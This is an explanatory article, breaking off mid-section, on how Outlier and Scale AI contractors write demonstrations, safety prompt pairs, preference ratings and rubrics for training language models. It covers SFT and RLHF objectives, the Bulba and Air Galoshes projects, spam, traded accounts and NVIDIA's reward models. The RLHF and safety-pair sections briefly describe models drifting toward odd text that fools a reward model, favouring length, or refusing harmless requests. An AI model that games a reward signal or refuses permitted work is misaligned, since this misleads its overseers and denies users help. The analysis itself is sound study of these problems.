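# What Outlier contractors produce for AI training: written answers, safety prompts, preference ratings and grading rubrics

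## What Outlier is and how its contractors' work enters training

Outlier is an online platform that pays people to write, rate and check material for companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Scale AI, a San Francisco data company founded in 2016, runs it. According to Outlier, Scale created the platform in 2023, when the boom in generative AI raised demand for training data that takes specialist knowledge to produce.

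The workers are contractors, though the company prefers to call them "contributors" or "experts". They choose their own hours and move between projects as clients' needs change. Outlier advertises more than 900,000 "verified experts" in 52 countries, and Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) also puts the workforce at 900,000. Verification only requires passing identity and skill checks, so the number working in any given week may be far smaller.

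Outlier usually asks its contractors for undergraduate-level knowledge of a subject, prefers people with or near a graduate degree, and expects good English. The people who give AI companies "human feedback" through Outlier are therefore not a cross-section of the public. Scale has also sought out journalists, and a company spokesperson praised their writing and reading skills to Nieman Lab. Business Insider interviewed more than 60 AI contractors, most of them on Outlier, in places including Kenya, New York and Istanbul. Across the wider industry, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job and people who recently earned advanced degrees.

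### Who buys the work

Until mid-2025 Scale supplied most of the best-known American AI developers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Meta's rivals reacted within days. OpenAI said it was winding down its work with Scale, xAI paused projects, and Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

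A lab's orders for training data reveal what it is trying to improve, which probably explains their worry. Scale makes a similar argument about Chinese labs. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) says the company refuses to sell to them partly because the data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it. A competitor of Meta could have the same concern about buying from Scale because Meta owns half of it, even though Meta's shares carry no votes.

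How much of the lost business came back is unclear. Scale's finance chief told CNBC (2025) in November 2025 that the company was "still in business with all our customers", but OpenAI, Google and xAI were missing from the customer list on its website and did not answer CNBC's questions. Later accounts disagree:

- Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), retelling a Reuters story of October 2026, names Meta, OpenAI and Google as clients.
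- An undated Outlier page names OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.
- Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), from 1 December 2026, lists the accountancy firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US defence department.

Meta is the only AI developer on all three lists. OpenAI and Google may well still buy from Scale, but there is no public data on how much.

Scale has meanwhile shifted towards business other than data labelling. Wang's interim successor, Jason Droege, spoke of expanding into applications and government work, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). The next chief executive, Francis deSouza, came from Google Cloud in August 2026. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) interpreted the choice as a sign that Scale now sees itself as an enterprise AI company. Scale AI (2026) reported record revenue for 2025 and over $1 billion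 in new business, a total that combines data and applications. In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs, though a spokesperson said the company was still investing in that business, according to Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026).

### How a contractor's answer changes a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, it processes a huge amount of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that really came next more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be useful. If given a question, it may produce five more questions,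 because lists of questions are common in its training text.

Contractors' work enters after that, in a stage developers call post-training. OpenAI established this approach before Outlier existed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with the help of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and Scale AI. The training procedure had three steps.

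**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning example answers for the model to imitate. The training set held about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions given to the model), most of them also written by contractors. Fine-tuning on a demonstration works just as pretraining does, except that the text to predict is now the contractor's answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made up of *T* tokens, the procedure minimises the loss

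$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_θ is the model with parameters θ, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability it gives to the answer's next token, once it has the prompt and the answer so far. If the model gives the contractor's next word a probability of 10%, that word adds 2.3 to the loss; at 50% it adds only 0.7. Lowering the loss therefore makes the example more probable, word by word. Nothing in the formula measures whether the answer is any good. A factual mistake or a clumsy opening pulls on the parameters as hard as the best sentence in the answer, so any check on quality has to come before training.

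**The reward model.** Judging answers is quicker than writing good ones. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much the contractors would like the answer.

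**Reinforcement learning.** The language model now writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts from users of OpenAI's service and no new human judgements at all. With such a reward, the method goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its core objective is to find the parameters that maximise

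$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score and π_SFT is the model as it stood after fine-tuning. The logarithm grows when the model gives an answer much more often than its starting version did, so the second term is a penalty for drifting away, and the number β sets its strength. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is only an approximation of people's judgement. Without it, the language model can drift towards odd text that scores well and that no contractor would have liked. (OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text, to limit the loss of other abilities.)

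To see what β does, suppose the fine-tuned model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, where *r* is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With β at 0.5, B rises to about 65%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, an answer that the fine-tuned model would practically never give has little chance of emerging, however high its score. Demonstrations therefore still matter during reinforcement learning, because they help determine which answers are available to reinforce.

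The effect was large enough that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The score *r* can also come from sources other than a reward model. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. For an open-ended question, a language model called a model grader can score the answer against a list of criteria. People still have to supply the known answers and the criteria, and this accounts for much of the expert work on Outlier.

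### What contractors hand in

| Kind of work | What the contractor hands in | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | A new or rewritten answer to a prompt | SFT, as a demonstration |
| Ratings and rankings | A judgement of which answer is better, often with the size of the gap or scores for particular qualities | Training of the reward model, which then scores answers in reinforcement learning |
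| Safety prompts | A harmful or borderline request, sometimes with a suitable reply or a rating of the model's reply | SFT or reward-model training; safety evaluation |
| Hard problems | A question that a current model gets wrong, with the correct answer | Reinforcement learning with an automatic check; SFT if there is a worked solution; evaluation |
| Rubrics | A list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one prompt | Reinforcement learning with a model grader; evaluation |

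Outlier describes three of these to applicants: challenging prompts, grading rubrics, and rating and ranking. For a challenging prompt, the contractor thinks of a question in their own field that a model would answer incorrectly, then writes the correct answer. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a contractor in India describes comparison work as analysing, validating and comparing two models' answers to one prompt. Written answers and safety prompts are the best documented, through Project Bulba, in which contractors rewrote answers for Google's Bard chatbot, and a separate project on harmful requests.

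Some prompts come from chatbot users instead of contractors. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta has hired people through Outlier and a rival platform, Alignerr, to review real conversations between its users and its chatbot. Four of these reviewers said the text included names, phone numbers and email addresses. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found from leaked documents that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, though no known evidence links that project to Outlier. Real conversations have an advantage over invented ones for training because they contain what users actually ask.

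Some of the work falls outside the table. It supplies raw material for a model to learn from, whereas the five kinds in the table mostly train a model how to respond. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors had recorded spoken conversations for xAI's voice models under the name Project Xylophone. In April 2026 the Guardian reported that Outlier workers had collected images and social-media material. Eastern Eye, covering the same accounts, wrote that contractors felt the tasks had gone beyond training models and into handling personal and sensitive data.

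### Training data and evaluation data

Several rows of the table end in "evaluation", which, unlike training, does not change the model's parameters. The developer runs the finished or partly trained model on a set of prompts and records how well it does, to compare versions or decide whether one is ready for release.

Training data and test data have to be kept separate, because a model that has trained on a test question may reproduce the answer from memory, which makes its score a poor measure of how it would handle a new question. Yet the contractor's task can be identical in both cases. The client decides later whether a chemistry problem with a checked answer will provide a reward signal in reinforcement learning or go into a private test set. Similarly, a harmful request can be paired with a good refusal to train the model how to respond, or held back to test whether that training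 worked.

A wrong answer key in training rewards the model for wrong answers, though thousands of correct items may dilute the effect. In a test set, the same mistake lowers the score a model can get by answering correctly, and a developer may spend weeks trying to fix a weakness the model doesn't have.

### What the companies disclose

Clients rarely identify the data they bought from Outlier. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety and training report that accompanied their release, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its sources. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 mentions information from "human trainers". Neither description names a supplier or gives a quantity.

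The law requires little more disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 2013, a training-data transparency law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners. It does not require them to disclose who wrote the answers or what instructions the writers followed. Disclosure is also limited for other kinds of human input. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes xAI's privacy policy on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and concludes that the policy does not directly address how usage data figures in training.

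Outsiders therefore rely on leaked guidelines (the project instructions that tell contractors what counts as a good answer), published datasets, company web pages and contractors' own accounts. Leaked guidelines are good evidence of what a client wanted, but weak evidence of what contractors delivered or what the client kept. Published datasets are better evidence of the finished work because anyone can inspect the ratings, but companies publish few of them, and those may not resemble the data they keep private. Contractors can describe a task in detail without knowing which model it was for. Some documents name only Scale AI, which also takes on work outside Outlier, so they cannot show that a particular answer or rating came through Outlier.

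Scale's own records appear to be much more detailed. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators over the monitoring of Outlier workers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Reuters report, the platform logs keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and the research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Scale rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. When *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reviewed the case in November, regulators had found no wrongdoing.

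## Answers and safety prompts written for fine-tuning

Much of the public information about how contractors write text for a model to imitate comes from Scale AI documents that Business Insider obtained in 2025. Some concern Project Bulba, in which contractors rewrote answers from Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. Another is "Air Galoshes Safety SFT", a 46-page guide for contractors on writing harmful and harmless requests and judging how a model should handle them.

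### Project Bulba

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. On Bulba, contractors took Bard's answers and wrote better ones. These rewrites are demonstrations, like the example answers used to train InstructGPT, but the contractor starts from the model's own attempt. Editing is usually quicker than writing from scratch. It also focuses training on the contractor's changes, which account for most of the loss because the model already gives a fairly high probability to most of the text left alone. However, a contractor working from a draft may keep its structure and overlook a mistake that reads smoothly.

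Managers then compared the rewrites with GPT-4's answers. *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (Rollet, 2025), the Business Insider article that made the project public, has the phrase "Make it BETTER than GPT" in its headline. A sheet from October 2023 labels 1,729 rewrites by how they compared with GPT-4's answers, a set about an eighth the size of InstructGPT's fine-tuning set. The documents also mention a 15% bonus for beating ChatGPT and a ban on contractors pasting its text into their answers.

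The ban was obviously meant to prevent breaches of OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to develop competing models with its output. Google had already been accused of using ChatGPT to train Bard. According to Android Central's *Former Google AI engineer claims Bard was trained using ChatGPT*, the former Google researcher Jacob Devlin made the claim soon after Bard's launch, and Google denied it.

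Scale AI and Google say that the Bulba comparisons were only evaluation, but the documents describe the work as helping to "train" Bard. These accounts are closer than they sound because the work involved two activities. Writing a better answer for Bard produces training material, while comparing that answer with GPT-4's is a form of evaluation. An ordinary evaluation tests a model's output, but here the managers were grading text that people had written. Grading training examples is quality control, which affects what the model learns if anyone acts on the grades.

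GPT-4 can influence Bard without any of ChatGPT's text entering the data if managers keep only the rewrites that beat GPT-4's answers. Suppose half the rewrites are long and neatly structured and half are short, and the long ones win 60% of the time and the short ones 30%. Two thirds of the rewrites that managers keep will then be long, and a model fine-tuned on them will tend towards long answers. Any other quality that helps a rewrite win, such as more headings or a more cautious tone, becomes more common in the same way.

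A bonus affects the answer earlier, while the contractor is still writing it. Someone who wants the extra 15% has a reason to read ChatGPT's answer and cover the same points. Managers may also change the guidelines after seeing which subjects rewrites tend to lose on, or order more work on those subjects.

No public document shows which of the 1,729 rewrites Google used, or whether it chose them based on the labels. If managers only counted wins to report progress, the labels didn't change the data. The bonus is harder to explain as evaluation alone, because it gave contractors a financial reason to write differently. So the companies may be right that Google did not train Bard on ChatGPT's output, but ChatGPT probably still affected the answers Google did train it on.

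### Air Galoshes and the use of pairs

The Air Galoshes guide covers requests a model may have to refuse. Its name suggests that the client wanted the results for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote harmful prompts, paired them with benign ones, and judged how the model should respond. Safety projects commonly sort harmful prompts by type of harm, such as violence, fraud, self-harm or hatred of a group.

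The benign prompt in each pair helps keep the model from learning to refuse too often. If a fine-tuning set contained only harmful prompts with refusals, a model that refused every prompt with 99% probability would have an average loss of 0.01, nearly perfect, counting only its first decision, whether to refuse or to help. Nothing in the set would train it to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. If the set also contained an equal number of benign prompts with helpful answers, the same model would give the correct response to a benign prompt a probability of only 1%, for a loss of 4.6, and its average loss would rise to about 2.3. A model that helped with everything would do equally badly, because it would fail on the harmful half.

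The choice of benign prompts also matters. If they were all about recipes and holiday plans, the model could get a low loss by refusing whenever a request mentioned poison or weapons. Pairing a harmful prompt with a similar benign one removes that shortcut. As a hypothetical example, a contractor might write a request for help poisoning someone and a parent's question about which garden plants are poisonous to toddlers. Both mention poison, so the word no longer predicts the right response. Unless the model picks up on the difference in purpose, it can do no better than refuse each request half the time, which gives an average loss of 0.69.

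Pairing harmful prompts with benign ones does not guarantee that the model learns the right difference. Contractors may unwittingly write all their harmful prompts bluntly and all their benign ones politely, and the model can then tell them apart by politeness alone. Varied writing helps prevent this, which is one reason for a developer to pay many people to write prompts instead of generating them from a template.

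Tests of finished models have the same design. FORTRESS, a benchmark that Scale AI published in 2025, has 500 harmful prompts by expert writers, each with a benign twin. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a version adapted to South Korea, describes the twin as a prompt with similar keywords or topics and a clearly innocent intent. Graders answer a short list of yes-or-no questions written for each task. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also tests models on both kinds of prompt, to distinguish a model that has become better at refusing harmful requests from one that just refuses more. Some of its benign prompts come from collections of innocent questions that look dangerous.

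The two scores can be far apart. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives FORTRESS results for a model from the company Writer, on scales where 100 is best. The model scored 96.4 for helpfulness on the benign prompts and 67.0 for safety on the harmful ones. The report calls this exceptionally good, which seems generous for the safety score. Both scores were measured with a system message, a set of standing instructions that Writer's service adds before the user's request. Without it, the safety score was 58.4. Fine-tuning on pairs therefore only partly determines which requests a product refuses, since a developer can noticeably change this with a system message, without changing the model's parameters.

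### The rule against personal judgement

The Air Galoshes guide told contractors to decide how the model should respond by following the guidelines rather than their personal judgement.

A shared rule for borderline prompts makes the contractors' examples more consistent. Suppose there is no rule, and 70% of the contractors who get the same prompt write a refusal while 30% write a helpful answer. The SFT loss is then lowest when the model refuses 70% of the time, rather than always following the majority. A user who asks the same question several times may get a refusal on one try and an answer on another. A shared rule also lets the developer, who has to answer for the product, set the policy, rather than leaving it to whichever contractors happened to be online.

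But no guide can remove judgement altogether. A contractor still has to decide whether a question about explosives comes from a curious student, and can only guess what the guide's writers would have wanted in cases it doesn't cover. When the guidelines are wrong, requiring contractors to follow them leads them all to make the same mistake, whereas mistakes made from their own views would differ and might partly cancel out. Their agreement then looks like high quality to anyone checking the data. A contractor who notices the problem is not supposed to correct it in the answer, so unless the project offers some other way to report it, the objection never reaches the people who wrote the policy.

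In safety training, then, human feedback mostly reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the 46-page policy. Contractors contribute the range of prompts and the wording, and they apply the policy to cases, but they don't decide what an AI system should refuse.

### Forbidden content and opting out

The guide put one topic off limits. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026), a Guardian article, quotes a source at Scale AI who said that the company as a whole takes on no projects involving child sexual abuse material or pornography. Anything a safety guide does not exclude may be part of the job, so contractors can spend hours thinking up requests that most people would not want to read.

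Scale AI says contractors can freely opt out of such work, but some contractors dispute that they can in practice. Down's report on other Outlier projects contains a similar conflict. The Scale AI source said that the company shuts down tasks when someone flags inappropriate content, and that nobody has to continue with a task that makes them uncomfortable. A doctoral student told Down that contractors had been promised a project without nudity or gore, but were still given audio from pornography to transcribe. Others said they badly needed the money.

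Both sides may be describing the same arrangement, since a contractor can be free to leave a project and still have no other work that week. Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* announces changes that could help, including a marketplace with more choice of work. Contractors can also name a back-up project, though this only helps if that project has tasks available.

The disagreement matters for the data as well as for the contractors' welfare. If people who find a subject distressing leave, those who remain may have a different sense of what is harmful. Those who are distressed but stay because they need the pay may rush. The ban on personal judgement should limit the effect of different views of harm, but it does not prevent rushing.

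### Spam and copied text

In June 2025 the magazine Inc. reported, from internal documents, that many contractors working on Bard did not do the task they were paid for. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, a programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to employ specialists in relevant fields, received a great deal of what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The contractors came through Outlier and Remotasks, an older Scale AI platform.

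Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid, and that some whom Scale AI removed came back using a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. A former manager of a review queue for Remotasks said that clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The same person said the staffing team once assigned 800 spammers to the project at the same time, with too few reviewers to find them. Staff received memos instructing them to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which is a crude filter because it also excludes honest experts.

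Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before any work went to customers. The former contractors were describing the work submitted to Scale AI, not what it sent to customers, so both accounts could be true if reviewers caught nearly all the spam. The queue manager's account makes that hard to believe. Nobody has published a figure for how much spam reached Google. Landymore wonders whether it might explain some of the errors in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, but offers no evidence of a connection.

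Some kinds of spam can do more harm than others. A reviewer can reject gibberish after reading one line. Catching a false claim in a fluent answer takes an expert, and SFT trains the model to reproduce the claim. Chatbot text is even harder to deal with because it may be good. It can still carry over another model's habits and errors, and the client pays for human expertise but gets machine output.

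Bulba's comparison with GPT-4 offered little protection against copied answers. An answer copied from GPT-4 should do about as well as GPT-4, so a manager looking for weak rewrites would probably let it pass. The bonus would also have made cheating more tempting, since a contractor could slightly improve ChatGPT's answer and submit something likely to win.

Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Such tools miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If a tool catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, and 100 of 1,000 answers come from a chatbot, it will flag 90 chatbot answers and 45 human ones. A third of the flagged answers would then be human-written. Detectors can miss far more AI text when someone is deliberately evading them. Indicator reported on an adversarial test of a different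 detector, Pangram, which labelled 504 of the 588 AI-generated samples in the final set as human. The tester was trying to fool Pangram, as a contractor avoiding detection would, so its ordinary error rate should be much lower.

Honest contractors can also produce poor data if they have too little time. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 Outlier workers in Europe, who described limits of around 20 minutes per task and half pay for anyone who ran over. Outlier released tasks in batches and did not pay workers for the time they spent waiting for one. A former worker, Clara (a pseudonym), described finishing each task as fast as possible and starting another before someone else took it. These terms discourage workers from checking doubtful facts, because the extra time can cost them pay, but the interviews do not measure how many errors resulted.

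### Traded accounts

A client that requests work from an Italian physicist may get it from someone with a different nationality and no physics background. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* examines Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people offer Outlier accounts for sale or rent. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone in Kenya or India. The person who buys or rents the account connects through a residential proxy, which makes their traffic appear to come from a private home in the right country and is harder to detect than a VPN.

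The reporters posed as a man in Spain and stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of his identity document. The trader helping them said he obtained ten accounts a day. They also posed as an account owner in Romania offering 40% of the earnings to someone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya responded. One said he had been working on a Canadian account whose owner let him keep half the earnings, and another sent images of his work on an Italian account, including project names and the proxy's address.

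This is good evidence that a market exists, but it's a poor guide to the market's size because traders have reason to exaggerate and some have nothing to sell. The reporters paid another trader $100 for an account and never received it.

Account trading does not necessarily make the data worse. Scale AI ran a large Remotasks operation in Kenya until March 2024, and many people there have more experience of the work than a newly verified graduate in Milan. The man with the Canadian account said poor work was what got accounts suspended. But with a traded account, the client no longer knows who wrote the answers. A degree check or a claim to be a native speaker applies only to the account holder. If several people share an account, its quality record mixes their work, and reviewers can no longer use it to decide which answers need a closer look. Most of a dataset may also come from one country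 even when it appears to represent several.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it uses behavioural signals to look for fraud and deactivates accounts where necessary. It did not directly answer whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is doing the tasks. Its controls seem to have had some effect. One Kenyan organiser complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and an American contractor in Germany had noticed many more bans.

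Scale AI has since described closer monitoring. According to Popular AI, an August 2026 notice says that on some projects a tool captures the contractor's screen about once a minute, and that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay. Contractors may refuse, but then they cannot do paid work on those projects. Screen images should make pasted chatbot text easier to catch, at least when the chatbot is open on the same screen. Repeated face and document checks make it harder to hand an account to someone else, though an owner who takes a share of the earnings can still complete them. The October 2026 privacy complaints cover both the identity checks and the tracking, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy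 Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

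## Preference ratings and the reward models built from them

AI companies rarely publish the preference ratings that train their reward models, but the chipmaker NVIDIA has done so twice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released about 7,000 rated pairs of answers, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000.

NVIDIA bought all the ratings in the 2024 dataset and about four fifths of those in the 2025 dataset from Scale AI. Both papers name Scale AI but not Outlier. The 2024 paper mentions the support team of Remotasks, Scale AI's older platform, so some of these raters may never have used Outlier. They still did the same kind of comparison that Outlier advertises.

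### From two answers to a number

A rater sees a prompt and two answers. After scoring each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, the rater compares them on a scale from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and writes a short reason. NVIDIA left zero off the scale so that raters have to prefer one answer, though they can reject the pair if both answers are useless.

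NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines rank following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. In one example, the prompt asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. One answer complies, while the other uses capitals and recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen, so the guidelines rate the first answer "much better". "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of personal preference. If two answers are otherwise equal, raters should prefer the shorter one.

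Three to five people rate each pair independently. NVIDIA then keeps the three ratings closest to one another, discards the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number. It does not train on pairs whose average rounds to zero. The first two rows below are NVIDIA's examples, and the last is hypothetical.

| Ratings | Three closest | Result |
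|---|---|---|
| -3, -1, 2, 3 | -1, 2, 3 | Discarded: they span four points |
| -1, -1, 1 | -1, -1, 1 | Discarded: the average, -0.33, rounds to zero |
| -3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Kept, with a preference of 2 for the second answer |

The limit on spread removed 10% of pairs, and 22% of the rest averaged zero. NVIDIA measured inter-rater agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

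The weighting squares the distance between two ratings, so a disagreement between -3 and 3 counts far more than one between -1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, so raters disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. It rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA selected the closest ratings and dropped sets of ratings that were widely spread, and to 0.878 without the zeros.

Filtering out pairs that raters disagree on doesn't explain why they disagreed. In the first row of the table, two raters preferred the first answer and two preferred the second. Perhaps one side missed a factual error, or perhaps the two sides wanted different things from an answer. Even if this pair is discarded, the reward model will still have to score similar answers during reinforcement learning.

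The higher kappa is also partly a result of the method, because NVIDIA calculated it on ratings it had chosen for being close. If five raters had no preference and each picked -1 or 1 by tossing a coin, at least three would pick the same number, so the pair would always pass the filter with apparently perfect agreement. With only three raters, it would pass a quarter of the time. Extra raters help to exclude an unusual judgement, but under this rule they can also make random ratings look like agreement. Slight preferences made up about a third of the results in the 2024 dataset, though nobody knows how many were guesses.

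### How ratings train a reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for estimating strength from the results of paired contests. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where *r_c* is the score of the chosen answer, *r_r* is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(-z)), which turns any number z into a probability. This loss ignores how strong the preference was. NVIDIA compared it with two versions that use the strength *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

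$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, and the raters' preference has strength 2. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater picks the chosen answer, so the ordinary loss is about 0.37. The margin loss is 1.46, because the gap is well below 2. The scaled loss is 0.74, twice the ordinary one, as if the pair appeared twice in the training data.

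The margin version uses the rating as the gap that should separate the two answers' scores, but "better" need not mean two units on the reward model's scale. The scaled version only gives strong preferences more weight. It did best on RewardBench, which has nearly 3,000 pairs of answers with a known better one, scoring 92.7% against 91.5% for each of the others.

All three losses depend only on differences between scores, so a score means little by itself. NVIDIA's best reward model, for example, scored RewardBench answers from about -33.5 to 2.7. Such scores can rank answers to the same prompt, but they can't show whether any answer is good enough.

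That model had first learned to predict the separate helpfulness scores. It reached 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. NVIDIA then used it to train Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with RLHF. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, compared with 79.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the answers, so the scores don't directly measure whether people liked them better.

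These results are out of date. By May 2025 the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, and NVIDIA had dismissed the test as no longer relevant. Reward models trained on the 2025 ratings reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests on which the best published reward models had scored 70.1% and 64.3%. The chat models in NVIDIA's comparisons date from 2024, so the figures show that bought ratings improved the models of that time, but they are little evidence of how the best reward models of late 2026 perform.

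### What the ratings taught

Training on raters' written reasons did not improve NVIDIA's models that read both answers and then generate a verdict, although the reasons should contain more information than a number. Models trained to write the reason first scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while those trained on only the choice scored 90.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out itself than by imitating people's explanations. The reasons were short and followed no fixed structure, and the dataset was small, so more careful explanations might still help. Written reasons are also useful for checking what raters paid attention to.

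Ratings can also teach a reward model a preference that the rating guidelines discourage. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer higher than one containing a deliberate error. The English reward model, trained on Scale AI's 2025 ratings, chose correctly 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The guidelines had told raters to penalize unnecessary length, but long answers often contain more useful detail, so a reward model can learn to favor length itself.

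A model trained on ratings from Translated, the vendor NVIDIA used for languages other than English, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% in the same test. Scale AI's raters often chose "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better" or gave ratings that cancelled each other out. This difference affects training because the scaled loss gives "better" (a rating of 2) twice the weight of "slightly better" (a rating of 1).

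NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier, with less difference between the answers. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI's ratings in the 2024 dataset were also mostly mild, which suggests that decisiveness isn't a fixed habit of the vendor. Translated's prompts came from the same older collection of ChatGPT conversations as the 2024 prompts, but so did the 2025 coding prompts, on which Scale AI's raters expressed strong preferences. Testing the explanations properly would require giving both vendors the same pairs.

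### Project Mint and real users' chats

Under the guidelines for Google's Project Mint, Outlier raters had to mark down answers that sounded "preachy". Whether a chatbot should moralise is a product decision, and users disagree about it. A rater who would welcome a reminder to drink responsibly still has to mark down an answer that includes one. The reward model receives only the resulting score, which doesn't show whether the rater was applying Google's policy or their own taste.

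A reward model can easily apply such a rule too broadly, because a lecture about alcohol and a warning not to mix it with a particular medicine may use similar phrases. Without examples that separate the two, like the paired prompts in Air Galoshes, the model may learn to penalise warnings in general. The instruction alone doesn't show how much any Google model changed.

On other projects, raters judge conversations that real users had with a chatbot. An Outlier contractor interviewed in Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) described reviewing anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT, usually in half-hour blocks. If a user had asked for a cover letter, she checked that the letter used the right experience from the job description and had a suitable tone. She also looked up scientific facts.

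*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) retells interviews in which contractors said they saw more personal data on Meta projects than on similar work for other clients. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but that they may access certain personal information on personalisation projects. A rater can hardly judge whether an answer suits a particular user without knowing something about that user. Even with that information, the rater has to guess what the user wanted and can't tell whether the answer later proved useful.

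Some chats never get a rating. The contractor who spoke to Nieman Lab had to flag explicit or sensitive chats instead of scoring them. Raters following NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines were also supposed to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. The reward model must then generalize from ordinary requests to some of the most consequential ones, unless the developer adds other data, such as the safety prompts described earlier.

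### Whose judgement a rating represents

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

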